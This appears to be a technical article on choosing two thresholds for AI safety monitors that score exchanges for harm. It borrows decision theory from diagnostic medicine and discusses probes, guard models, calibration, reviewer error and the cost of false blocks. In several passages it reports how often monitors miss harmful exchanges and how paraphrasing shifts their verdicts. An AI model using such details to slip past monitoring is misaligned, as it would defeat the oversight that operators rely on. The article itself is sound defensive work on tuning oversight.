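# Setting block, escalate and pass thresholds for AI safety monitors with methods from diagnostic medicine

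## Monitor scores, two thresholds and three actions

An AI safety monitor is software that scores each exchange with an AI model, or each action the model takes on a user's behalf, for how likely it is to be harmful. The operator sets two thresholds because some scores in the middle justify neither letting an exchange through nor stopping it. The system passes exchanges that score below the pass threshold and blocks those that score above the block threshold, in both cases without further checks. Scores between the two form the indeterminate zone, and the system escalates these cases for review, which may be done by a person or by a stronger and slower model.

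Diagnostic medicine has had this problem for much longer. When doctors measure a blood marker, a low value makes a disease unlikely, a high value makes it likely, and a value in between means they need another test. The terms medical statisticians developed for such results apply to monitors almost unchanged.

### Where the score comes from

The kind of monitor that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters. It produces a harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds an alert threshold. Because the large model has already done most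 of the computing, the probe reduced output speed by only 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor.

Other monitors read the text itself. A guard model is a language model trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. A prompted model is a general-purpose language model instructed to judge the text. Both require running a second model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the added delay and computation as the reason for turning to probes. It also describes separate input and output monitors as now standard for frontier models.

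It is unsettled which kind of monitor best separates harmful exchanges from benign ones. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes did better than much larger prompted models and the smaller guard models. But Alfano and colleagues describe probes as usually less accurate than a language model reading the text, though their own probe was an exception. For setting thresholds, a monitor's design matters less than the fact that all these monitors score some benign exchanges higher than some harmful ones.

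### What a single cut-off does

The simplest policy has one threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as its signal crosses a fixed value. The system may then halt the model, call a stronger checker or bring in a human. The threshold determines how often the monitor interrupts harmless exchanges and how often it misses harmful ones.

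Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are benign. The prevalence, or share of exchanges that are harmful, is then 0.1%. Scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for benign exchanges and mean 3 for harmful ones, and both distributions have standard deviation 1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of benign cases that it leaves alone. The positive predictive value is the share of blocked cases that are harmful. With a single cut-off, and every exchange above it blocked, the day looks like this:

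| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful exchanges missed | Benign exchanges blocked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 67 | 66,740 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.87% | 500 | 1,349 | 27% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 99.997% | 841 | 32 | 83% |

None of these thresholds gives an acceptable policy. At 1.5, nearly 99 of every 100 blocks affect harmless users, and at 4, the monitor lets through five of every six harmful exchanges. Because harm is so rare, the negative predictive value (the share of passed cases that are benign) is above 99.9% in every row, but it would reach 99.9% even if the service passed everything.

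McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that a medical test with only two outcomes has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, while on a continuous scale the physician can adjust them by moving the cut-off. Raising one lowers the other, so improving both requires a better signal. An experiment by Schirmer and colleagues on step-by-step mathematical solutions illustrates this. At a tolerated false alarm rate near 30%, an external checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solving model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, caught about half.

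The invented monitor is roughly as good as a strong real one. At a cut-off of 1.645, it flags 5% of benign exchanges and catches 91% of harmful ones. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, and the probe then caught 93.1% of harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The comparison with the invented monitor is loose because they chose difficult benign traces and counted passages instead of whole exchanges. Even with a monitor this good, flagging 5% of benign traffic in the example would affect almost 50,000 people a day.

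Real monitors also differ widely in their default thresholds. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models on the same roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, which is similar in size, flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. An operator who relies on either model's yes-or-no verdict is using a threshold they didn't choose.

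### From a score to a probability

To decide what to do with an exchange that scores 3, an operator needs the probability that it is harmful. The likelihood ratio supplies the link. It is the number of times more common a result is among harmful cases than among benign ones. For an exact score s in the example, it is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the benign curve:

LR(s) = exp(−(s − 3)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(3s − 4.5)

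Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then says:

odds of harm after the score = odds of harm before the score × likelihood ratio

Before the monitor runs, the odds of harm are 1 to 999. A score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of exp(4.5), about 90, which raises the odds to 90 to 999, a probability of 8.3%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of harm at score s are the log of 1/999, which is −6.91, plus the log of the likelihood ratio, 3s − 4.5. The sum is 3s − 11.41. Harm is as likely as not at a score of about 3.8.

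The 8.3% applies to an exchange right at the cut-off of 3. It is lower than the table's positive predictive value of 27% because the 27% is an average over every exchange scoring above 3, including some far above it. The 8.3% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly, because only exchanges near the cut-off would be treated differently.

Some monitors compute a likelihood ratio directly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, whose score estimates the log of the ratio between a text's probability under the label "unsafe" and its probability under the label "safe". They convert the score to a probability that the text is unsafe by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a likelihood ratio of 90 becomes 98.9%. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the same ratio gives a probability of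 only 8.3%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor is calibrated, about 8% of the exchanges to which it assigns a probability of 8% turn out to be harmful. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Lek and colleagues report an error of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for a competing model, Qwen3Guard.

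Hu found all six general-purpose models in the main comparison overconfident, and tried to correct this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one fitted number. The best divisors ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The resulting probabilities are better calibrated, but they separate harmful from benign exchanges no better than before, because dividing every log-odds by the same number leaves the order of the exchanges unchanged. Temperature scaling also does not correct for a change in prevalence. Hu fitted the divisor on data that was half harmful, and a monitor well calibrated on that data would still overstate the probability of harm if only 0.1% of exchanges were harmful.

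### Three results instead of two

Medical studies have traditionally summarised a test in a two-by-two table, with the result positive or negative and the disease present or absent. Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, objected that many results are neither positive nor negative, and that investigators were leaving those patients out or putting them in the wrong cells. They proposed a six-cell table and redefined sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratio to fit it. In 1990 the physician Alvan Feinstein argued more broadly that binary models misdescribe clinical work because doctors decide among three zones. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, credits both with early tables of this kind.

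For a monitor, the three results are the three actions. With a pass threshold of 2 and a block threshold of 4, which are placeholders until costs enter the calculation, the example gives:

| | Passed (below 2) | Escalated (2 to 4) | Blocked (above 4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 159 | 683 | 159 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 976,272 | 22,696 | 32 | 999,000 |
| Share of all exchanges | 97.6% | 2.3% | 0.02% | 100% |
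| Share harmful | 0.016% | 2.9% | 83% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.16 | 30 | 5,000 | |

(Because of rounding, the entries in the harmful row add up to one more than its total.) The lower three rows follow the format that Biswas recommends in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* for reporting on medical devices with a middle zone. Simel and colleagues used "yield" for the share of tests that give a clear positive or negative result. The equivalent for a monitor is coverage, the share of cases decided without review. Here it is 97.7% for all exchanges but only 32% for harmful ones, so the outcome of most harmful exchanges depends on review.

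Measures designed for a two-by-two table become ambiguous when escalation adds a middle column. Biswas sets out the usual ways to compute sensitivity from such a table, and they give very different results in the example. Sensitivity is 16% if only blocks count as detections and 84% if escalated cases count too. Excluding escalated cases gives 50%, which doesn't correspond to any policy the service could run.

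Studies often exclude inconclusive results, which makes the test look more accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, gives the example of a bladder cancer scan for which 15% of results were inconclusive. Excluding those patients gives the scan a positive predictive value of 99%. Counting them as positive, as doctors would if the scan replaced the existing first examination, lowers that value to 58%. Shinkins and colleagues also pooled earlier reviews covering 1,156 diagnostic accuracy studies and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether inconclusive results had occurred.

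Monitor researchers also leave out unclear cases, though in their studies the correct label is unclear rather than the test result. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label each passage through a series of policy questions, and a passage got a label only if every plausible path through the questions led to the same answer. The 93.1% detection rate therefore covers only passages with a clear answer. Hu likewise left out the items in one source dataset that human raters had placed at the midpoint of a five-point scale. Both choices are reasonable for training and comparing models, but the resulting accuracy figures are probably higher than an operator would see on live traffic, which includes unclear cases.

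Medical writers also use "indeterminate" more strictly than the phrase "indeterminate zone" suggests. Simel and colleagues, whose definitions *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* adopts, call a result intermediate if it lies between clearly positive and clearly negative, and indeterminate if its likelihood ratio is 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. The escalated group above has a ratio of 30 and is intermediate. A score of 1.5 has a ratio of exactly 1, so an exchange with that score has the same 0.1% chance of being harmful as it had before scoring, and the service passes it. A result is uninterpretable if the test itself failed. In Hu, 2 of 8,388 model outputs were unreadable, and Shinkins and colleagues would report such results separately from the table.

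### Two meanings of "uncertain"

An operator who calls a score uncertain may mean that the score is noisy, so a second scoring could come out differently, or that the score is stable but the case is ambiguous. Landsheer makes the same distinction for medical tests, between measurement error and inconclusiveness about the patient. Shinkins and colleagues suggest repeating the test as a practical check, since a valid inconclusive result should come back inconclusive again.

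Model-based scores can be very steady on identical text. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports very small spreads for most models when a judge model scored the same outputs three times. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that the verdicts of six prompted models shifted when the same responses were translated or paraphrased, more so for advice in regulated fields such as finance than for violence. Running a monitor twice on the same input is therefore likely to understate its noise. Noise matters most near a threshold, where a small shift changes the action. Averaging scores over several rewordings might reduce it.

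Averaging repeated scores does not help when the case itself is ambiguous. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each with the fraction of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's probability for a comment varied over five repeats with a standard deviation of only 0.009. Yet when the model gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of the raters had called the comment toxic. This is a problem for any scheme with two thresholds, because a comment scored at 0.97 is probably above the block threshold and would be blocked without review. Yadav found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided the raters. Asking the model six narrower questions, about insults, threats and so on, and counting the borderline answers worked much better. However, the model's plain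 confidence was better for finding the automatic decisions most likely to have bad consequences.

Some of that disagreement among raters would remain however much the monitor improved. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), which has several AI agents judge the same content, distinguishes cases where agents interpret the content differently from cases where they interpret it the same way but reach opposite verdicts. Better context or a better model may resolve the first kind of disagreement. The second kind is about values, so someone has to decide which values the policy puts first. The example with two bell curves leaves all of this out, because every exchange in it is definitely harmful or definitely benign, every score is exact, and the only uncertainty comes from the overlap between the curves.

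## Deriving the thresholds from costs and reviewer accuracy

The pass and block thresholds of 2 and 4 were placeholders. To replace them, an operator needs to know how much harm each kind of wrong decision does, what a review costs and how often reviewers err. Pauker and Kassirer did this calculation for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test and act on its result, or treat at once. If the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. The doctor should treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test if it is between the two.

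For a monitor, passing an exchange corresponds to withholding treatment, reviewing it corresponds to testing, and blocking it corresponds to treating. The probability of disease before the test corresponds to the probability of harm that the operator calculates from the monitor score. Se and Sp in the formulas below are therefore the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The monitor's own accuracy affects the decision only through the calculated probability of harm.

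The right thresholds depend heavily on the consequences of a wrong decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African study in which clinicians chose how to manage hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. For unstable inpatients, their choices implied testing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 0.08% and 23%. For stable inpatients, the range was 8.2% to 97%. The test was the same for both groups, but a missed diagnosis is more dangerous for an unstable patient.

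### The threshold without review

Suppose first that the operator can only pass or block. Let passing have a value of zero, whether or not the exchange is harmful. Blocking a harmful exchange then gains B, and blocking a benign one loses H. If p is the probability that the exchange is harmful, the expected value of blocking is

pB − (1 − p)H

This is zero when pB = (1 − p)H, which gives the single threshold:

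p = H / (H + B)

Mandell illustrates the formula in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* with a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected heart attack. Suppose the drug kills 1% of the patients who aren't having a heart attack and saves 3% of those who are. The doctor should then give the drug when the probability of a heart attack is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that B and H are both differences between two outcomes. In medicine, B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. For a monitor, B is the harm that the block prevents. This may be much less than the harm the user intends, for example if the user can get the same help from another model.

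In the running example, let H = 1 and B = 100, so stopping one harmful exchange is worth 100 false blocks. The single threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%, which corresponds to a score of 2.27. An exchange just above this threshold is about 99% likely to be benign, but the operator should still block it if review isn't available.

### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

A reviewer blocks a harmful exchange with probability Se and a benign one with probability 1 − Sp, and every review costs c. The expected value of each action is then:

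- pass: 0
- block: pB − (1 − p)H
- review: p·Se·B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − c

The expression for review predates the medical literature on thresholds. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) reports that Charles Sanders Peirce used it in 1884, without the cost c, to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

The pass threshold is the probability at which review and passing have equal value:

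p·Se·B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − c = 0

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p[(1 − Sp)H + Se·B] = (1 − Sp)H + c

and therefore

pass threshold = [(1 − Sp)H + c] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]

The block threshold is the probability at which review and blocking have equal value. Subtracting the value of blocking from the value of review leaves

(1 − p)Sp·H − p(1 − Se)B − c = 0

The first term is the gain from benign exchanges that the reviewer releases, and the second is the loss from harmful exchanges that the reviewer wrongly lets through. Solving for p gives

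block threshold = [Sp·H − c] / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B]

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) reaches the same formulas by comparing expected costs. On a graph of expected cost against probability, each of the three actions is a straight line, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which the line for testing crosses the other two.

If review is free, the formulas follow from likelihood ratios. As de Rooij and colleagues explain for medical tests, a positive result at the lower threshold raises the probability exactly to the single threshold, and a negative result at the upper threshold lowers it to the same value. Outside the range between these two thresholds, the result can't change what the doctor should do. A reviewer with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 for a verdict of "harmful" and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 for a verdict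 of "benign". With free review, the indeterminate zone would therefore run from 0.056% to 8.7%.

### When an indeterminate zone is worth having

Review has a cost, so it must improve decisions by enough to pay for itself. For exchanges the operator would otherwise pass, its value rises with p, because there is more harm to catch. For exchanges the operator would otherwise block, its value falls with p, because there are fewer benign exchanges to release. Böttcher and Felder show that the value of a test peaks at the single threshold, where treating and not treating are equally good. Substituting p = H/(H + B) into the expression for review gives the peak value:

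HB(Se + Sp − 1)/(H + B) − c

An indeterminate zone is worth having only if this is positive, so the condition is

c < HB(Se + Sp − 1)/(H + B)

In the example, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.85/101, or 0.84, so a review may cost up to 84% as much as a false block. At exactly that cost, the pass and block thresholds meet at 0.99%. If review costs more, the formulas put the pass threshold above the block threshold, and the operator should use the single threshold instead. For a reviewer who guesses at random, Se + Sp equals 1, so the limit is zero and review is not worthwhile at any cost above zero.

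### The thresholds in the running example

Let c = 0.1, so that ten reviews cost as much as one false block. The pass threshold is

(0.05 + 0.1)/(0.05 + 90) = 0.17%, a score of 1.67

and the block threshold is

(0.95 − 0.1)/(0.95 + 10) = 7.8%, a score of 2.98

An exchange with a 2% chance of being harmful falls between them. Blocking it is worth 2 − 0.98 = 1.02, while reviewing it is worth 1.8 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 1.65.

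The table compares a day's results under these thresholds with those under the single threshold. Net benefit here is the number of harmful exchanges stopped, minus 0.01 for each false block and 0.001 for each review.

| | Single threshold at 2.27 | Thresholds at 1.67 and 2.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges stopped | 768 | 868 |
| Benign exchanges blocked | 11,700 | 3,750 |
| Reviews | 0 | 46,300 |
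| Net benefit, in harmful exchanges | 651 | 784 |

Review reduces both kinds of error. However, the reviewer makes about 2,300 of the remaining 3,750 false blocks, because nearly all escalated exchanges are benign.

Raising the cost of review from 0 to 0.1 triples the pass threshold, from 0.056% to 0.17%, but lowers the block threshold only from 8.7% to 7.8%. The higher pass threshold halves the number of reviews, which would otherwise be about 95,000 a day.

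The block threshold depends mostly on how many harmful exchanges the reviewer misses. If the reviewer never errs, the thresholds simplify to c/B and 1 − c/H, which is close to Chow's rule in machine learning, and the indeterminate zone runs from 0.1% to 90%. If the reviewer misses one harmful exchange in ten, the upper end falls to 7.8%, because sending a probably harmful exchange to that reviewer is riskier than blocking it.

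Se and Sp have to describe the reviewer's performance on escalated exchanges. Böttcher and Felder assume that the errors of different tests are independent once the patient's true condition is known, but they acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice. Monitor and reviewer errors are likely to be correlated too, since an exchange that confuses a monitor may also confuse a reviewer. If the reviewer's sensitivity on escalated exchanges were 0.70 and specificity 0.85, the escalation zone would shrink to between 0.36% and 2.4%. An operator who measured the reviewer on easy cases would escalate exchanges that should have been passed or blocked.

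### Costs that developers state indirectly

AI developers rarely publish values for H and B, but some publish choices that imply their ratio. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers set a probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the rate of missed attacks. They explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts.

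It looks as if a false positive matters ten times as much as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and harmful exchanges are rare, so a single miss changes the miss rate far more than a single false positive changes the false positive rate. If the prevalence is π, the implied ratio for individual exchanges is

H/B = (50/5) × π/(1 − π)

At an assumed prevalence of 0.1%, this is 10/999, or about 0.01, so one miss counts as much as about 100 false positives, the same ratio as in the running example. At a prevalence of 1%, a miss would count as much as about ten false positives under the same weights.

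The researchers had earlier given misses a weight of 1, which at a prevalence of 0.1% makes one miss count as much as 20 false positives. They changed the weight because the miss rates were extremely high. For the probe design they used in most of their experiments, the change cut the miss rate on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%.

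A third weight, of 2, applies to the rate of flagging "hard negatives", benign cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The researchers consider it acceptable to flag these occasionally. Because the weight applies to a rate, the cost of flagging each question also depends on how common hard negatives are. If they made up 1% of traffic, the weights would make flagging one about four times as costly as flagging an ordinary prompt. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so this weight affected the comparison of probes on test data but not their thresholds.

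Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's trade-offs without numbers. It says that Anthropic's classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, and that this margin was much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The threshold formula produces a safety margin whenever B is much larger than H. If the two were equal, the single threshold would be 50%, and an operator would block only requests that were probably harmful.

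According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries went to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. A fallback like this reduces H because the user still gets an answer, and a smaller H justifies a lower threshold.

In August 2026, Anthropic updated the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. The company may not have changed its view of the costs. It had also rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and a more accurate classifier blocks fewer benign queries even if H and B stay the same.

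### Asking people for the costs

To choose H and B, an operator can start by setting H to 1 and asking the people responsible for the policy how many false blocks they would accept to stop one harmful exchange. If the answer is 100, B is 100. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a medical version of this question. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each useful one. This doctor has a threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

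The question of how many false blocks an operator would accept to stop one harmful exchange has to be about exchanges near the threshold. Under the single threshold in the running example, there are about 15 false blocks for each harmful exchange stopped over the whole day, but 100 for each one at the threshold. An operator who accepts 100 to 1 and lowers the threshold until the daily average reaches 100 to 1 will block far too much.

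To estimate c, the operator can ask how many reviews would be worth doing to avoid one false block. The answer should account for the harm a review does to the user, as well as wages and computing costs. Böttcher and Felder similarly add the harm a test does to the patient to its financial cost. For a monitor, the equivalent harms are the delay to the user and the loss of privacy when a person reads the exchange.

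Some people find it easier to rate each outcome separately. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example with a cost of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for correctly doing nothing. B is 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5 − 0 = 5, so the threshold is 5/(80 + 5), or 5.9%. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, an interviewer asks a doctor to rate the regret each error would cause on a scale from 0 to 100. This scale might work poorly for severe misuse, because it has little room for ratios of several hundred to one.

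Asking people directly for a threshold seems less reliable than calculating one. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors said they wouldn't treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from benefits and harms put the threshold at 2% to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were similar to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks into a threshold. One possible reason is that they consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than one caused by failing to treat. In a Rwandan study, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

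People who set monitor thresholds could have the same bias, or the opposite one if they expect more blame for a miss than for a false block. Asking them for H and B separately reveals such a preference, so colleagues can debate it. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, adapted a formal group-consensus method for this purpose. A group method suits a monitor better than individual interviews because one policy applies to everyone who uses the service. The group should include users, or people who can speak for them, since users bear most of the harm from false blocks.

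The costs must also stay separate from the monitor score. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the threshold model fails when the same outcome enters both the probability and the value assigned to it. Some monitors give higher scores to more severe content. If an operator treats such a score as a probability and also raises B for severe harms, the operator counts severity twice.

### Harms that are hard to price

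The most serious objection to this method is that nobody can credibly estimate B for a catastrophe. A second problem is that both thresholds fall towards zero when B is extremely large. In the running example, once B exceeds about 8,500, the operator should block even an exchange with the average 0.1% chance of being harmful.

The expected harm that a block prevents gives a first estimate of B, the benefit of blocking a harmful exchange. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) estimates the harm from AI misuse by multiplying the number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage per success. The estimate is meant to show when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to a single exchange. Suppose that blocking a harmful exchange has a one in a million chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, which is the financial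 threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. B is then $1,000, and if a false block costs $10, the ratio of benefit to cost is 100 to 1.

Every number in that calculation is open to dispute. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cyberattacks cause about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that there is too little evidence to give any number for biological weapons.

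An operator can respond to this uncertainty by calculating the thresholds for a range of values of B. With H, c and the reviewer's accuracy unchanged, the example gives:

| B | Pass threshold | Block threshold | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% (score 2.44) | 44% (score 3.72) | 7,700 |
| 100 | 0.17% (score 1.67) | 7.8% (score 2.98) | 46,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.017% (score 0.90) | 0.84% (score 2.21) | 170,000 |

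Each tenfold increase in B lowers both thresholds by about three quarters of a point, so people who disagree about B by a factor of two would set nearly the same thresholds. People who disagree by a factor of 100 would review none of the same exchanges, because the zone for B = 1,000 ends below where the zone for B = 10 begins. Medicine has disagreements of this size too. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, some patients would tolerate no extra bleeding to prevent a blood clot, while others would accept 22 bleeds. The threshold for prescribing a blood thinner falls from 5.9% when a clot is rated as bad as a bleed to 0.3% when it is rated 22 times as bad.

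Much of the range in B comes from combining different harms, so it helps to set separate thresholds for each type. An operator might use B = 10 for spam and B = 1,000 for help with biological weapons. Doctors also vary their thresholds. In the South African tuberculosis study, the probability at which clinicians would treat was close to zero for unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis and above 70% for stable patients with possible tuberculosis of the lungs. To use separate thresholds, an operator needs a monitor that gives a probability for each type of harm, because the operator can't tell from a single score for "harmful" which B to use.

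A third option is to set a hard limit on one kind of error instead of assigning costs to errors. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads a model's internal states, sets the threshold to catch as many harmful responses as possible while flagging at most 10% of safe ones. Schirmer and colleagues choose a threshold that provably keeps the monitor's error risk under a chosen level. An operator can also limit misses, for example by requiring that at most 5% of harmful exchanges pass without review.

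A hard limit on an error rate still implies a value of B relative to H. In *AERIC*, raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10% increased the share of harmful responses caught from 76.6% to 89.8% with the model Qwen3-8B. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that would mean about 390 extra false alarms for each extra harmful response caught, so the higher limit makes sense only if B is at least 390 times H. In the running example, a 5% limit on harmful exchanges passed without review puts the pass threshold at a score of 1.36, which is the right threshold if B is about 257. An operator who doesn't want to choose B in advance can calculate the value that a proposed limit implies and judge whether it is plausible.

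Hard limits also have practical problems. The Gemini researchers sometimes used hard cut-offs on false positive rates but found them too confusing, because small changes could make the measured result jump. A limit also holds only for traffic like the data used to set it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from one public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from another collection, filtered in the same way.

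## Computing the two cut-offs from labelled scores

An operator who can't estimate H and B can instead set both thresholds from a labelled set, a collection of exchanges with known monitor scores and known to be harmful or harmless. Medical researchers have developed four methods for deriving two cut-offs from labelled scores.

| Method | Targets the operator chooses | Uses prevalence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
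| Two-graph ROC | Sensitivity and specificity | No | Two cut-offs |
| Grey zone | Share harmful among blocked and among passed cases | Yes, as a separate input | Two cut-offs, or only one if a target is out of reach |
| Uncertain interval | How close to chance the undecided scores must be | No | An interval around the score where the two distributions cross |
| Safety-Aware ROC | Positive and negative predictive value | Yes, that of the labelled set | Two cut-offs and a measure of the undecided area |

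### Targets for sensitivity and specificity

A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows how a test's sensitivity and false positive rate change together as the cut-off moves. The cut-offs themselves don't appear on it. Greiner, Sohr and Göbel (1995), in *A modified ROC analysis for the selection of cut-off values*, drew sensitivity and specificity as two separate curves with the cut-off on the horizontal axis. They tried this two-graph ROC on an antibody test, using blood from 50 dogs with confirmed *Borrelia* infections and 44 negative samples. For a monitor, the steps are:

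1. Calculate sensitivity and specificity on the labelled set at every possible cut-off.
2. Choose a target for both, usually 90% or 95%.
3. Set the pass threshold at the highest score where sensitivity still meets the target, and the block threshold at the lowest score where specificity meets it.

In the running example, targets of 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity give a pass threshold of 1.36 and a block threshold of 1.65. At that specificity, the service still blocks 5% of benign traffic, which is 49,950 exchanges a day, along with 912 harmful ones. Only 1.8% of blocked exchanges are harmful. Reviewers receive 37,700 exchanges, of which 38 are harmful. This is the same 0.1% rate as in all traffic, so reviewers would find as much harm in a random sample of the same size.

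Stricter targets slowly raise the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful, but they also send many more exchanges to escalation. With both targets at 99%, 7% of blocked exchanges are harmful, and the service escalates about 240,000 exchanges a day. Biswas considers it an advantage that the method doesn't require the prevalence. That is useful when the prevalence is unknown, but it also means the method can't account for how rare harm is.

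If the target is too low, the cut-offs come out in the wrong order. In the example, the sensitivity and specificity curves cross at a score of 1.5, where both are 93.3%. If the operator asks for only 90%, the pass threshold is 1.72, which is above the block threshold of 1.28. Greiner's group treated tests with this reversal as nearly ideal and recommended a single threshold for them. But with a single threshold at 1.5, nearly 99 of every 100 blocks affect harmless users.

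The curves are also uncertain when the labelled set is small. *Two-graph receiver operating characteristic* (Reichenheim, 2002) presents software that draws confidence bands around them. In an example with 279 cases, the sensitivity where the curves crossed was 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 90%. The interval is wide because sensitivity is estimated only from the positive cases, and there were fewer than 100 of them.

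### Targets for the probability of harm

Coste and Pouchot (2003), in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, start from how likely the disease must be after the test for the doctor to rule it in or out. Landsheer illustrates the steps with their example of iron deficiency in children. The doctor estimates that 10% of the children tested are deficient. Missing a deficient child is serious, so at most 0.1% of the children ruled out may be deficient. Treatment has few side effects, so it is enough if 70% of the children ruled in are deficient.

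Bayes' rule converts each target into a likelihood ratio:

required ratio = target odds / odds before the test

The required likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)/(0.1/0.9) = 21 for ruling in and (0.001/0.999)/(0.1/0.9) = 0.009 for ruling out. The blood marker was too weak to meet such demanding targets, so 88% of the children fell in the grey zone.

For the running example, suppose the operator wants at least 90% of blocked exchanges to be harmful and at most 1 in 10,000 passed exchanges to be harmful. The odds of harm before scoring are 1 to 999, so the share of harmful exchanges that fall in a zone, divided by the share of benign ones, must be at least 8,991 for blocking and at most 0.1 for passing. A block threshold of 4.22 meets the first requirement, because 11.1% of harmful exchanges and 0.0012% of benign ones score above it, a ratio of about 9,100. A pass threshold of 1.69 meets the second,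 because 9.5% of harmful exchanges and 95.4% of benign ones score below it, a ratio just under 0.1. Each day, the service then blocks 111 harmful exchanges and 12 benign ones, passes 95 harmful ones, and sends about 46,000 exchanges to review.

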